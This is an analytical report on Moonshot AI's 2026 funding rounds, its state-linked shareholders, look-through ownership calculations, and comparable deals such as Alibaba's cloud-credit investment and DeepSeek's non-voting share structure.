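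Some Chinese accounts do not fit this timeline. 龙 reports in *报道：月之暗面启动新一轮融资、剑指300亿美元估值，半年估值翻七倍* that the valuation rose to about $18 billion during the three rounds of January and February. By that account, Moonshot had already reached the valuation that Bloomberg said it was still seeking in March. DoNews' *半年估值暴涨近7倍，月之暗面再启20亿美元融资* (2026) dates the last of these rounds, worth $700 million, to March. If so, Bloomberg may have been describing that round, and talks on the May round could have begun as late as April.

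DoNews is the weaker source because it says Moonshot's five completed rounds raised almost $6 billion, but its own figures add up to $4.4 billion. The extra $700 million could also have come from a separate round before the March talks produced the May round. *Kimi maker Moonshot valuation set to quadruple to $18 billion* (CnTechPost, 2026) cites a mid-February China Star Market report that Moonshot had already started a further round at a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion.

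The talks therefore probably began before the guidance. Bloomberg's story of 14 March came almost six weeks before its report on the NDRC, and "in recent weeks" would not usually mean that long. But in March Bloomberg did not know who was taking part, and the round later doubled in size. Moonshot could have started with one group of possible investors and raised the second billion from another after hearing from the NDRC.

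### How far the rules explain the investors

The guidance only weakly explains why Meituan invested. Chinese investors were already leading Moonshot's rounds. CnTechPost names Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital and Andon Health, a Chinese medical device maker, as joint leaders in February. All four were existing shareholders, as Meituan seems to have been. No report mentions an American investor that wanted to join the May round but had to withdraw. Even a strict ban on American money would have left Moonshot free to approach investors from Singapore or the Gulf, so it cannot explain why Moonshot chose a food delivery company and a telecoms operator.

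The CSRC's pressure is a better explanation, especially for China Mobile. It began in January, before the March talks, and gave Moonshot a reason to want shareholders who could own part of a mainland company without special arrangements. The August *Financial Times* report that 杨 summarises links Moonshot's state-backed investors directly to its hopes of approval.

But that report came three months after the May round, and Moonshot's plans had changed in between. While Moonshot was still asking for a waiver, it hoped to keep the Cayman company, so it had less reason to choose investors suited to a mainland one. No report gives a date for the waiver request or for when Moonshot gave up on it. If it gave up in March or early April, the planned move could have shaped most of the investor list, but if it gave up only in May, it had probably already found Meituan, China Mobile and CPE.

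## Government funds among Moonshot's shareholders

The first reports of the May round named one state-owned company, China Mobile, and no government funds. Within two weeks, Chinese media had added several government funds to the list of shareholders. A report in August traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to government bodies. Those bodies mostly hold their shares through funds that someone else manages, so it is easy to read too much into the percentage.

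### The names added in May

On 19 May the financial news service Cailianshe reported that state-owned investors had appeared on Moonshot's latest shareholder list. The report, reproduced in PulseAugur's *Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot secures state-backed funding*, names Guozhi Investment, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and China Mobile. Yicai Global's English summary omits Guozhi. Two days later Cheng, citing unnamed sources, listed the Beijing fund, China Mobile and an investment fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group.

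The Beijing fund is the best documented of these. Bloomberg also named it as an existing shareholder in a July story, which The Business Times ran as *China’s Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value* (2026).

Guozhi and the Guosheng fund may be the same investor. The two lists of names are otherwise identical, and both funds are based in Shanghai. The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* describes Guozhi's owner as a Shanghai state-asset manager, a description that would also fit Guosheng. But Guosheng has other funds, and neither list gives any fund's full legal name. The May reports added two government funds to the shareholder list if Guozhi and the Guosheng fund are the same, and three if they are not.

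It is also unclear whether these funds bought their shares in the May round. Cailianshe mentioned the $2 billion round separately, as happening at the same time, so some of the funds could have invested in a January or February round. No report gives the amount any of these funds invested.

### Who controls the funds

Beijing's city government set up the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund at the end of 2023, with about RMB10 billion, to develop the local AI industry. Moonshot is based in Beijing, which makes it an obvious candidate for investment. The fund had already invested in Baichuan, another Beijing developer of language models, in 2024, so like Meituan it was backing competing laboratories.

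A 2025 newsletter from Shanghai's state-assets regulator lists Guosheng among the companies owned by the city government. In April 2026 the regulator told the companies it supervises that their investment funds should serve technological self-reliance and new industries. It encouraged them to set up venture funds that invest early, in small companies and for the long term. Moonshot was worth $20 billion in May and is based in Beijing, so an investment by a local Shanghai fund would not have fit that advice well. The same problem would not have arisen for a national fund with a manager in Shanghai, which is another reason to think that the Guosheng fund was Guozhi.

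Guozhi manages the National AI Industry Investment Fund, according to Zhang (2025) on the technology site TMTPost. Almost all of the fund's money, RMB60 billion, came from Big Fund III, China's third national semiconductor fund. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) gives the total as RMB60.06 billion, or about $8.2 billion.

Big Fund III has 19 state shareholders, including the large state-owned banks. The Finance Ministry has the biggest stake, as Fortune (2024) reported when the fund was set up. Ownership of the National AI Industry Investment Fund therefore traces back to the central government, while a Shanghai manager makes the investments. The October Sina article comparing three national funds names the industry ministry and the Finance Ministry as the AI fund's founders. The AI fund can invest only in AI and has a life of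 13 years, somewhat longer than that of an ordinary private equity fund.

The same article lists Moonshot as an investment of the National AI Industry Investment Fund and doesn't mention Moonshot when describing China Mobile's own chain-leader fund. Moonshot's appearance in the article's keywords is therefore no longer a reason to think that China Mobile invested in Moonshot through the chain-leader fund.

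### The national fund's part in the July round

The National AI Industry Investment Fund was among the lead investors when Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July. KrASIA and Exame's *Moonshot AI atinge avaliação de US$ 35 bilhões após nova rodada* (2026) both report this, but they are not independent confirmations because each relies at least partly on Bloomberg. If Guozhi invested in the spring on behalf of this fund, July was the fund's second purchase of Moonshot shares.

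The fund has not published a list of its investments. According to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), industry ministry official Wei Wei said on 19 October that the fund had backed a batch of projects, but did not name the companies or give the amounts. The Sina article compiles about 16 investments from company registers and news reports. For Moonshot, it gives the size of the whole round but not the fund's share.

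One of the fund's other investments gives an idea of the possible scale. It put RMB1.4 billion, about $200 million, into Kling, Kuaishou's AI video business. The same sum would have bought a small part of Moonshot in July:

$200 million ÷ $35 billion = 0.6%

The fund also had a practical reason to buy. By October, 21 months after its founding, its known investments totalled about RMB5.4 billion, less than a tenth of its money. In August a vice-minister had said that the industry ministry wanted AI funds to attract other finance and invest more, according to Xinhua's *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水”* (2026). Few private Chinese AI companies can take in hundreds of millions of dollars at a time, so a fund that may invest only in such companies would have had to consider Moonshot, whatever the government thought of Kimi.

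### How WireScreen traced the owners

WireScreen traced the ownership of Moonshot's Beijing company as of 6 August. The company register listed thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen followed each shareholder's ownership back to the people or institutions at the end of the chain. It found more than thirty of these ultimate owners, including eighteen government bodies.

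The percentages come from multiplying the stakes along each chain. In an invented example, a city agency supplies 30% of the money in a fund, and the fund owns 10% of a company:

agency's look-through stake = 30% × 10% = 3%

If the agency had also supplied half the money in a second fund that owned 2% of the company, that would add 1%, for a total of 4%. WireScreen did this calculation for every ownership chain it could follow, then added up the stakes of the eighteen government bodies.

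| Ultimate owner | Look-through stake in the Beijing company |
|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund | 7.4% |
| Shenzhen Municipal Finance Bureau | 2.7% |
| SASAC, the central government's owner of state companies | 1.3% |
| Yangzhou city government | 1.0% |
| Shanghai's state-assets regulator | 0.8% |
| Thirteen other government bodies, 0.1% to 0.6% each | 4.9% |
| Total | 18.1% |

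The National Council for Social Security Fund, the largest owner on this list, is an unusual government investor because it manages a reserve for China's future pension costs and so needs a good return. It accounts for about 41% of the government total (7.4 ÷ 18.1). Much of the state money in Moonshot may therefore have the same purpose as money from a private pension fund, although the council also supports national technology policy through some of its funds.

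One of those funds was visible without any tracing. On 9 July 凤凰网's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported two new shareholders in the Beijing company, a technology innovation fund for the Yangtze Delta with "social security fund" in its name and a Shenzhen partnership called Hexie Growth III. They are probably the "technology-innovation fund" with 4.0% and the "growth fund" with 11.8% in WireScreen's summary of the register. A reader who noticed "social security fund" in the register would have doubted that Moonshot was entirely private, although WireScreen writes that a reader of the register would call it that.

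The technology innovation fund cannot explain the whole 7.4%, even if the council supplied all its money. At least 3.4% must come through other shareholders. Hexie Growth III is the most likely route, since it is by far the largest fund on the register. The council would have to have supplied about 29% of that fund:

3.4% ÷ 11.8% = 29%

### Ownership without votes

Hexie Growth III appears to be one of the yuan funds run by IDG Capital, a venture capital firm that has backed Moonshot for years. If so, IDG votes the fund's 11.8% stake. Government bodies that invested in the fund share in the profit, but they normally can't tell IDG how to vote.

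In the invented example, the agency has a 3% look-through stake but no votes in the company, because the fund's manager casts all the votes that come with the fund's 10% stake. If an agency instead managed the fund but supplied only 1% of its money, it would have a look-through stake of 0.1% and control 10% of the votes.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund is close to this second case. The Finance Ministry supplied RMB60 billion of Big Fund III's RMB344 billion, or about 17%. If the national fund owned 1% of Moonshot, the ministry's indirect stake would be about 0.17%, and banks and other state shareholders would hold the rest. Yet Guozhi would vote the whole 1%, and the ministry's influence over Guozhi would probably be greater than its percentage stake.

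According to WireScreen's data, Yang Zhilin held 51.8% of the Beijing company. That is enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote alone, though Chinese company law requires two-thirds for some decisions, such as mergers and changes to the company's articles. The government bodies' 18.1% is too small to block even those decisions. These conclusions assume that every share carries one vote and that no investor has negotiated a veto, but Moonshot has not published its shareholder agreements.

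WireScreen also found state money outside the 18.1%. It attributes 4.5% to state enterprises, 3.6% to guidance funds (government funds that try to steer private money into chosen industries) and 1.8% to state-linked insurers. WireScreen says the figures for state enterprises and guidance funds should not be added to the total. Adding them could count the same shares twice, because a government body may own the enterprise that supplied the money.

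WireScreen sells ownership data, so it benefits when ownership looks hidden and its tools seem necessary to uncover it. This affects the report's presentation, which emphasizes the contrast between no government bodies on the register and eighteen behind it, but it is no reason to doubt the register entries. Checking the calculation would require the full ownership chains, and the report names only five of the eighteen bodies and few of the funds in between.

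### A register that kept changing

The 51.8% and the 18.1% were probably out of date soon after WireScreen collected them. The Beijing company increased its registered capital three times in the summer of 2026. Yang held 79% in the spring, when the registered capital was RMB1 million. If Yang received none of the new shares in the first increase, that stake fell to:

79% × (1.00 ÷ 1.524) = 51.8%

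This matches WireScreen's figure for Yang exactly, so WireScreen's data almost certainly show the register after the first increase, reported on 9 July. TMTPost's *月之暗面增资至224万元，增幅约47%* reported the second increase on 14 August, and 界面新闻's *月之暗面增资至约1158万元，增幅约417%* (2026) reported the third in September.

| Increase reported | Registered capital afterwards | Yang's stake if Yang received no new shares |
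|---|---|---|
| Before the increases | RMB1.00 million | 79% |
| 9 July | RMB1.524 million | 51.8% |
| 14 August | RMB2.24 million | 35.3% |
| 24 September | RMB11.58 million | 6.8% |

The last figure is hardly believable for a founder who still runs the company. More likely, the company made the September increase by converting some of the money investors had already paid into registered capital and giving all shareholders new shares in proportion to their holdings. Companies often do this before a listing, and it leaves everyone's percentage unchanged.

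The August increase is harder to interpret. If it brought in new shareholders, Yang may have fallen to about 35% and lost the majority. The government bodies' 18.1% would have shrunk too, unless some of the new shareholders also had government money behind them:

18.1% × (1.524 ÷ 2.24) = 12.3%

The Beijing company was likely to gain shareholders, because Moonshot was moving its foreign investors into it at the time. Until the move was finished, a stake in the Beijing company could overstate the holder's share of the whole group. As a hypothetical example, if investors absent from the register owned half of the group, 18.1% of the Beijing company would be about 9% of Moonshot. But some government money may also have gone into the Cayman company, where WireScreen could not see it.

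### Whether the May investors are on the register

None of the four investors named in the first announcements is among the shareholders that WireScreen or the Chinese press has identified. Those shareholders are Yang, co-founder Zhou Xinyu, a Tencent vehicle, Hexie Growth III, the social security technology fund and a Qingdao fund called Huayue Chuangzhi. The Qingdao fund held 4.233% in late July, according to 财联社's *Kimi完成F轮超35亿美元融资 国产模型有望向高价值场景渗透* (2026), and its investors include an exhibition company listed in Shenzhen. About seven shareholders remain unidentified, and Long-Z, China Mobile or CPE could be one of them or an investor in one of the funds.

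The timing fits the May round well. 星岛头条's *月之暗面Kimi新一轮融资启动 投前估值升至315亿美元* (2026) reported on 30 June that the $20 billion round had just closed, which also supports the idea that the investors signed in May and paid later. The first change to the register became public nine days after the report.

The amount fits less well, because the new shares in that first change made up about 34% of the enlarged Beijing company, while the May investors bought 10% of Moonshot. Either some investors from earlier rounds came onto the register at the same time, or the new stakes look larger because the Cayman shareholders are missing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is enough to tell which new shares came from the May round.

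The government funds reported in May are just as hard to find in WireScreen's figures. Shanghai's state-assets regulator has 0.8%, which could come from a Guosheng fund or from Shanghai companies that invested in the social security fund's Yangtze Delta vehicle. No Beijing city body is among the five largest government owners. If the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund was on the register, either the city's share was at most 0.6%, or WireScreen counted the fund elsewhere, perhaps as a guidance fund. The national fund's July purchase is probably missing too, since the July round closed weeks after the register change that WireScreen seems to have used.

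### Research on government investors

The government funds that own shares in Moonshot are part of a large programme of state venture capital. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports, from data on government and private venture funds in China, that government funds invested about $184 billion in some 9,600 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of roughly $19 million each.

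The government funds invested in more parts of the country than private funds did. They also chose firms that looked weaker at the time, such as those that had produced less software, but these firms later grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private funds tended to invest in a company after government funds had, especially when the company had a weak record and its home town's government had invested directly. One interpretation is that local officials know things about nearby companies that distant investors don't, so the government's investment is a useful signal.

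Moonshot is almost the opposite of this pattern. It is in Beijing, where private venture capital is plentiful, and HSG and Alibaba backed it long before the Beijing fund did. At a valuation of $20 billion, it hardly needed a government fund to show investors that it was promising. Private investors did put in a lot of money after the May reports, but the release of K3 in July explains this much better than the government fund's investment does.

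The study therefore gives little reason to expect that government money will make Moonshot grow faster. Even for smaller firms, it doesn't establish that the funds caused the growth, because firms with weak records have more room to improve and a local government that invests in a company may also become its customer.

*Investing with the Government* (2024), a field experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu, gives a better idea of the possible drawbacks of taking government money. They surveyed managers of Chinese venture capital and private equity funds and the institutions that invest in such funds. Together, the participants accounted for nearly $1 trillion in assets. They rated invented profiles of possible partners, in which details such as government ties were varied at random. Participants knew that their ratings would help match them with real partners, which gave them a reason to answer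 honestly.

On average, private fund managers rated investors with government ties lower than otherwise similar investors without them. The dislike was strongest among the best-performing managers and absent among government-owned ones. Follow-up surveys suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions.

These managers were choosing investors for their funds, so the result applies most directly to a firm like IDG, which would have had to accept government bodies as investors in Hexie Growth III. It applies to Moonshot only by analogy, though a start-up also has to worry about interference, and a successful one can usually find money elsewhere.

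Moonshot could have turned down government investors in July. Demand for that round was more than three times the target, and the company closed it early, 聯合新聞網 reported. It still let a national government fund help lead the round. If Moonshot dislikes government investors as much as the best fund managers do, it must have expected something valuable in return or thought it unwise to refuse. One benefit could be the help with listing approval that the *Financial Times* reported in August. Wang Peng, the researcher Cheng quotes, thinks government investors also bring computing power and data, but no report describes a government fund arranging either for Moonshot.

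Moonshot may also have given up little control by accepting government investment. No government fund is known to have a board seat at Moonshot, and Yang probably still controlled most of the votes when the national fund invested. But the same fund obtained a vote in DeepSeek that commercial investors did not get, so its stakes are not always passive.

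## Two comparable deals: Alibaba in Moonshot and the DeepSeek round

Meituan and China Mobile have not disclosed the terms of their May investments, but some terms of two similar deals have become public. When Alibaba invested in Moonshot in 2024, it paid for many of its shares with computing time. In DeepSeek's first outside round, in June 2026, several large companies reportedly accepted shares without voting rights.

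### What Alibaba bought in 2024

Alibaba is an online retailer with a large cloud business, which rents out computers. In February 2024 it led the $1 billion round that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion. Moonshot had been valued at $300 million in its first funding, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024).

A few months later, Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) said the company had invested about $0.8 billion in total for about 36% of Moonshot, in preferred stock. This disclosure, for the fiscal year that ended in March 2024, contradicts WireScreen's claim that Alibaba never confirmed the size of its stake. Owners of preferred stock usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold, but the report does not list the rights attached to these shares.

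The 36% is slightly more than $0.8 billion would have bought in the February round:

$0.8 billion ÷ $2.5 billion = 32%

Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even $0.85 billion would have bought only 34%. Alibaba probably bought some of its shares earlier or from another shareholder, at a lower price. The phrase "a total of" in the annual report also suggests more than one purchase.

### What Alibaba holds now

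Alibaba does not seem to have published a newer figure, and press estimates run from the mid-teens to 36%. The top of that range is probably out of date, because Moonshot has issued many new shares since 2024. If Alibaba had neither bought nor sold any shares, the four rounds with known prices, from the end of 2025 to July 2026, would have diluted its stake as follows:

36% × 0.88 × 0.93 × 0.90 × 0.90 = about 24%

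The calculation treats all four valuations as post-money. It leaves out a 2024 round, the approximately $700 million raised at an unknown price early this year, the last private round, and any shares for staff. Together, these could bring the stake below 20%.

On the other hand, Alibaba has bought more shares. It helped lead the round of more than $700 million in February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026), though how much it invested is not public. To stay at 36%, Alibaba would have had to buy 36% of every new issue, or about $2.7 billion of the $7.4 billion that Moonshot raised between the end of 2025 and July. No report describes purchases on that scale. A stake of 15% to 25% is a reasonable guess.

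Even 15% would be worth $7.5 billion at the October valuation of $50 billion, more than nine times what Alibaba paid in 2024. Alibaba's exact stake may not become public until Moonshot publishes its listing prospectus, because in November Moonshot was still moving investors from the Cayman company to the Beijing one.

### How cloud credits pay for shares

Just under half of Alibaba's $800 million was in cloud credits, according to two people familiar with the deal quoted in Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a repost of a *Financial Times* article. Cloud credits are a prepaid right to use a provider's computers, and Moonshot could spend these only with Alibaba.

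Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals with American AI start-ups, but they transferred cash, which the start-ups agreed to spend on the investors' cloud services. Alibaba reportedly put this part of the money into an escrow account, which holds funds until agreed conditions are met, instead of handing it over, and could count it as incoming revenue.

Suppose the credits were worth $400 million. Alibaba puts $400 million in escrow and receives the same amount in Moonshot shares. As Moonshot trains its models on Alibaba's machines, the money moves from escrow to Alibaba's cloud business. When the credits run out, Alibaba has its $400 million back and still owns the shares. Its only costs are running the machines and losing whatever other customers would have paid to use them.

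If each dollar of computing cost Alibaba 60 cents to provide (an invented figure), the shares would have cost it $240 million instead of $400 million. Alibaba's cloud sales would also have grown by $400 million, although Alibaba had supplied the money itself. An investor reading Alibaba's accounts would therefore want to know how much of its cloud growth came from companies it had funded.

Moonshot had good reasons to accept. American export controls had made advanced chips scarce in China, and Alibaba had bought large numbers of them before the rules tightened. A Chinese AI scientist told the *Financial Times* that computing was worth more than cash because a cluster of 10,000 chips was very hard to access. But Moonshot could not use the credits to pay staff or rent cheaper machines elsewhere. A person quoted in the same article said start-ups that depended on a few internet companies for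 funding had less power to negotiate cloud prices, so Moonshot may also have paid a high price for the computing.

Alibaba still supplied Moonshot in 2026. A July Bloomberg report, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*, said Moonshot trains and runs Kimi on about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba called the H200 claim groundless but did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia processors.

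The 2024 credits have probably run out. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of this size would cost:

20,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 = about $350 million a year

Just under $400 million in credits would therefore cover little more than a year of today's use. Moonshot presumably used much less computing in 2024, so the credits would have lasted longer then. The company most likely now pays Alibaba in cash, some of it from later investors. The agreement also means that Moonshot had a large computing supplier as a shareholder before China Mobile invested, or very soon afterwards.

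### Why Alibaba and Tencent fund their rivals

Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and Tencent also has its own. Yet Tencent has invested in all five leading independent laboratories that WireScreen studied, and Alibaba has invested in three.

The best-documented reason for Alibaba's investment in Moonshot is cloud sales. Alibaba's cloud business had grown slowly since 2022. After the company cancelled plans to list that business separately, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, took direct charge of it. Wu personally oversaw the investments in Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba wanted to earn money from its stock of chips before newer ones reduced their value.

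In August, MiniMax raised the limit on its three-year spending with Alibaba Cloud from $375 million to $1.2 billion, according to TechNode, though it may spend less. Alibaba owns 12.6% of MiniMax, so it profits from the laboratory's growth as both a supplier and a shareholder.

The stakes also hedge against Alibaba's own models falling behind. Kimi has beaten Qwen on several tests, which disappointed some Alibaba employees because both teams had similar computing resources, Bloomberg reported. If customers move from Qwen to Kimi, Alibaba loses some sales of its own model but can still earn money from Moonshot's computing and from the rise in Moonshot's shares. Alibaba is still competing with Moonshot, and announced Qwen3.8 days after K3 came out. Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

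Alibaba's shares closed 3.7% higher, which etnet linked to that announcement and the news of Moonshot's listing plans. But Tencent gained 3.5% that day and Meituan 3.2%, so most of Alibaba's rise may have been unrelated to Moonshot.

Tencent's reasons are less clear. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Fights Tencent for Dominance Over AI in China* (2025) contrasts Alibaba's reliance on its cloud business with Tencent's use of WeChat's many users. Tencent also has a cloud business, so cloud sales may matter to it too. The Information reported that in 2024 Tencent was in talks to invest in Moonshot at a $3 billion pre-money valuation. Tencent later helped lead the February 2026 round, but neither its total investment nor its stake is public. No report describes Tencent paying with cloud credits.

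Investors can also receive shares in return for services other than computing. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, offered start-ups promotion on its app in exchange for equity, two people told the *Financial Times*. Meituan could make a similar offer because its app has a large audience, but nobody has reported that it made one to Moonshot.

### DeepSeek's terms

DeepSeek had no outside investors before June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for its research through High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang also runs. DeepSeek then raised about RMB51 billion, or $7.4 billion, at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. Liang invested RMB20 billion, Tencent RMB10 billion and CATL, a battery maker, RMB5 billion. JD.com, IDG and the game company NetEase each invested about RMB3 billion.

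These commercial investors hold their stake in DeepSeek indirectly, through a partnership that Liang manages. They share in the gains but have no board seat and no vote in the partnership or in DeepSeek. They also accepted a five-year lock-up. If it runs from June 2026, they must wait until mid-2031 to sell, more than three years longer than Moonshot's May investors expect to wait.

EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* reports that the investors receive financial information and priority in later funding rounds. IDG and some others used that priority in the next round, a few months later.

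The National AI Industry Investment Fund, the government fund that also helped lead Moonshot's July round, put in about RMB1 billion on different terms. It invested in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no lock-up, as Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, also reports, citing The Information. WireScreen puts the fund's stake at 0.28%, which implies a valuation close to the low end of the reported range:

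RMB1 billion ÷ 0.28% = about RMB357 billion, or $52 billion

The accounts of these terms rely largely on unnamed sources, though the Chinese company register confirms some of the structure. Liang could insist on the terms because DeepSeek did not need the money to survive. CIW argues that DeepSeek raised the money to keep researchers. Several had left for companies including Xiaomi and ByteDance, and DeepSeek could not price staff options convincingly unless outside investors agreed on a valuation.

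### What a small voting stake can do

Liang controlled all of DeepSeek's votes before the round. According to CIW, he bought new shares in April that raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, and a partnership he controlled held the other 66%. CIW says he had about 84% control, but that figure probably measures his share of the profits, not of the votes. By August, WireScreen put his economic interest at 81.6%.

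With 0.28% of the votes, the national fund cannot pass or block a decision. At a Chinese limited company, blocking the most important decisions takes more than a third of the votes. Any shareholder can inspect the company's accounts and the minutes of shareholder meetings, and can ask a court to cancel a decision taken improperly. These rights would help the fund learn about a plan early and object to it, but Liang could still carry it out.

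A small stake can give an investor more influence when it comes with a board seat, because directors help make decisions that never reach a shareholder vote. In 2021 a state-linked company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. There is no report that the national fund got a board seat at DeepSeek.

CIW concludes that companies doing business with DeepSeek are in effect dealing with Liang and the Chinese government. The government certainly has influence over DeepSeek, but mainly because it regulates AI and must approve a stock market listing, and the 0.28% adds little to that influence.

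Small stakes could matter more at Moonshot, because Yang may have lost his majority of the Beijing company's votes in August. If he now has 35% of the votes, he needs other shareholders' support to win a contested vote. A 1% stake would seldom decide the result alone, but it could help either side.

### Meituan and China Mobile invest in DeepSeek

DeepSeek raised another RMB105.5 billion in the autumn, at a post-money valuation of RMB615.5 billion. China Mobile invested RMB8 billion (about $1.2 billion), according to World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*, which summarises a report by The Information. The article also lists Meituan among several companies that each invested roughly RMB1 billion to RMB3 billion. China Mobile and Meituan therefore both own part of one of Moonshot's main rivals.

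The Chinese company register supports the figure for China Mobile. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that China Mobile's investment company supplied 7.65% of a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek's operating company:

7.65% × 17.265% = 1.3% of DeepSeek

RMB8 billion ÷ RMB615.5 billion = 1.3% of DeepSeek

The two methods agree. The name of China Mobile's investment company, 中移投资, also makes it slightly more likely that China Mobile Investment Holdings was the buyer in the Moonshot round. Meituan's range is 0.2% to 0.5% of DeepSeek, which is similar in value to the RMB1.4 billion that Long-Z put into Moonshot in May.

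Most outside investors in this second round again had no votes, and DeepSeek left them almost no room to negotiate. Some state investors stayed out because they would not join the partnership structure, but state-linked investors provided 27% of the money, up from 2% in June. China Mobile was one of them, so state ownership alone did not lead it to insist on votes.

According to World Journal, industrial investors mostly hoped to work with DeepSeek later on applying its technology, while financial firms cared more about the valuation and expected return. China Mobile did not need shares to apply the technology. Shanghai Daily's *With telecom carriers on board, DeepSeek emerges as national AI powerhouse* reported in February 2025 that China Mobile and the two other big state telecoms operators had already built DeepSeek's model into their services. China Mobile bought its stake more than a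 year and a half later, which may bring closer cooperation.

### Comparing the May investments with these deals

In the table, "known" means a company's own publications or the company register support the point, and "reported" means only press reports do. "Undisclosed" means none of these sources contains the information.

| Point | Alibaba in Moonshot, 2024 | Tencent in DeepSeek, June 2026 | Meituan in Moonshot, May 2026 | China Mobile in Moonshot, May 2026 |
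|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | About 36% | About 2.8%, through a partnership | Reported: about 1% bought in May; older shares undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Votes | Not stated in the annual report | None, reportedly | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Services tied to the money | Cloud credits for just under half the price, reportedly | None reported | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Investor's competing products | Qwen models | Its own models | Known: LongCat models | Known: Jiutian models |

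The national fund fits the table poorly because it has no model to sell. It got voting rights with its 0.28% of DeepSeek, while Tencent invested ten times as much and reportedly got none. Stake size is therefore a poor guide to terms, and Meituan's 1% of Moonshot could come with anything from no voting rights to a board seat.

Competing products didn't prevent any of these investments. Meituan and China Mobile also have products that compete with Moonshot's. Alibaba had an obvious way to profit from a rival's success, by renting it computers, and China Mobile could do the same. Meituan has no comparable cloud business, so payment in computing is an unlikely explanation for its stake.

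The 2024 deal is also a reason not to assume that the $2 billion raised in May was all cash. The first reports on Alibaba's investment gave only the round's size and valuation, and the credits became public about three months later. Seven months after the May round, no similar report has appeared about China Mobile. This makes it somewhat less likely that China Mobile made a large payment in computing, but a small one could easily have gone unreported.

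Bargaining power probably also affected the terms. In 2024 Moonshot was a young company that needed scarce chips, and Alibaba supplied most of the round. By May 2026 Moonshot was worth eight times as much and had raised about $1.9 billion in the months before the round. Long-Z provided only a tenth of the new money, so it had less leverage than Alibaba had to ask for special rights. But Moonshot still needed outside money for computing, so it could not dictate terms as freely as DeepSeek did a month later.
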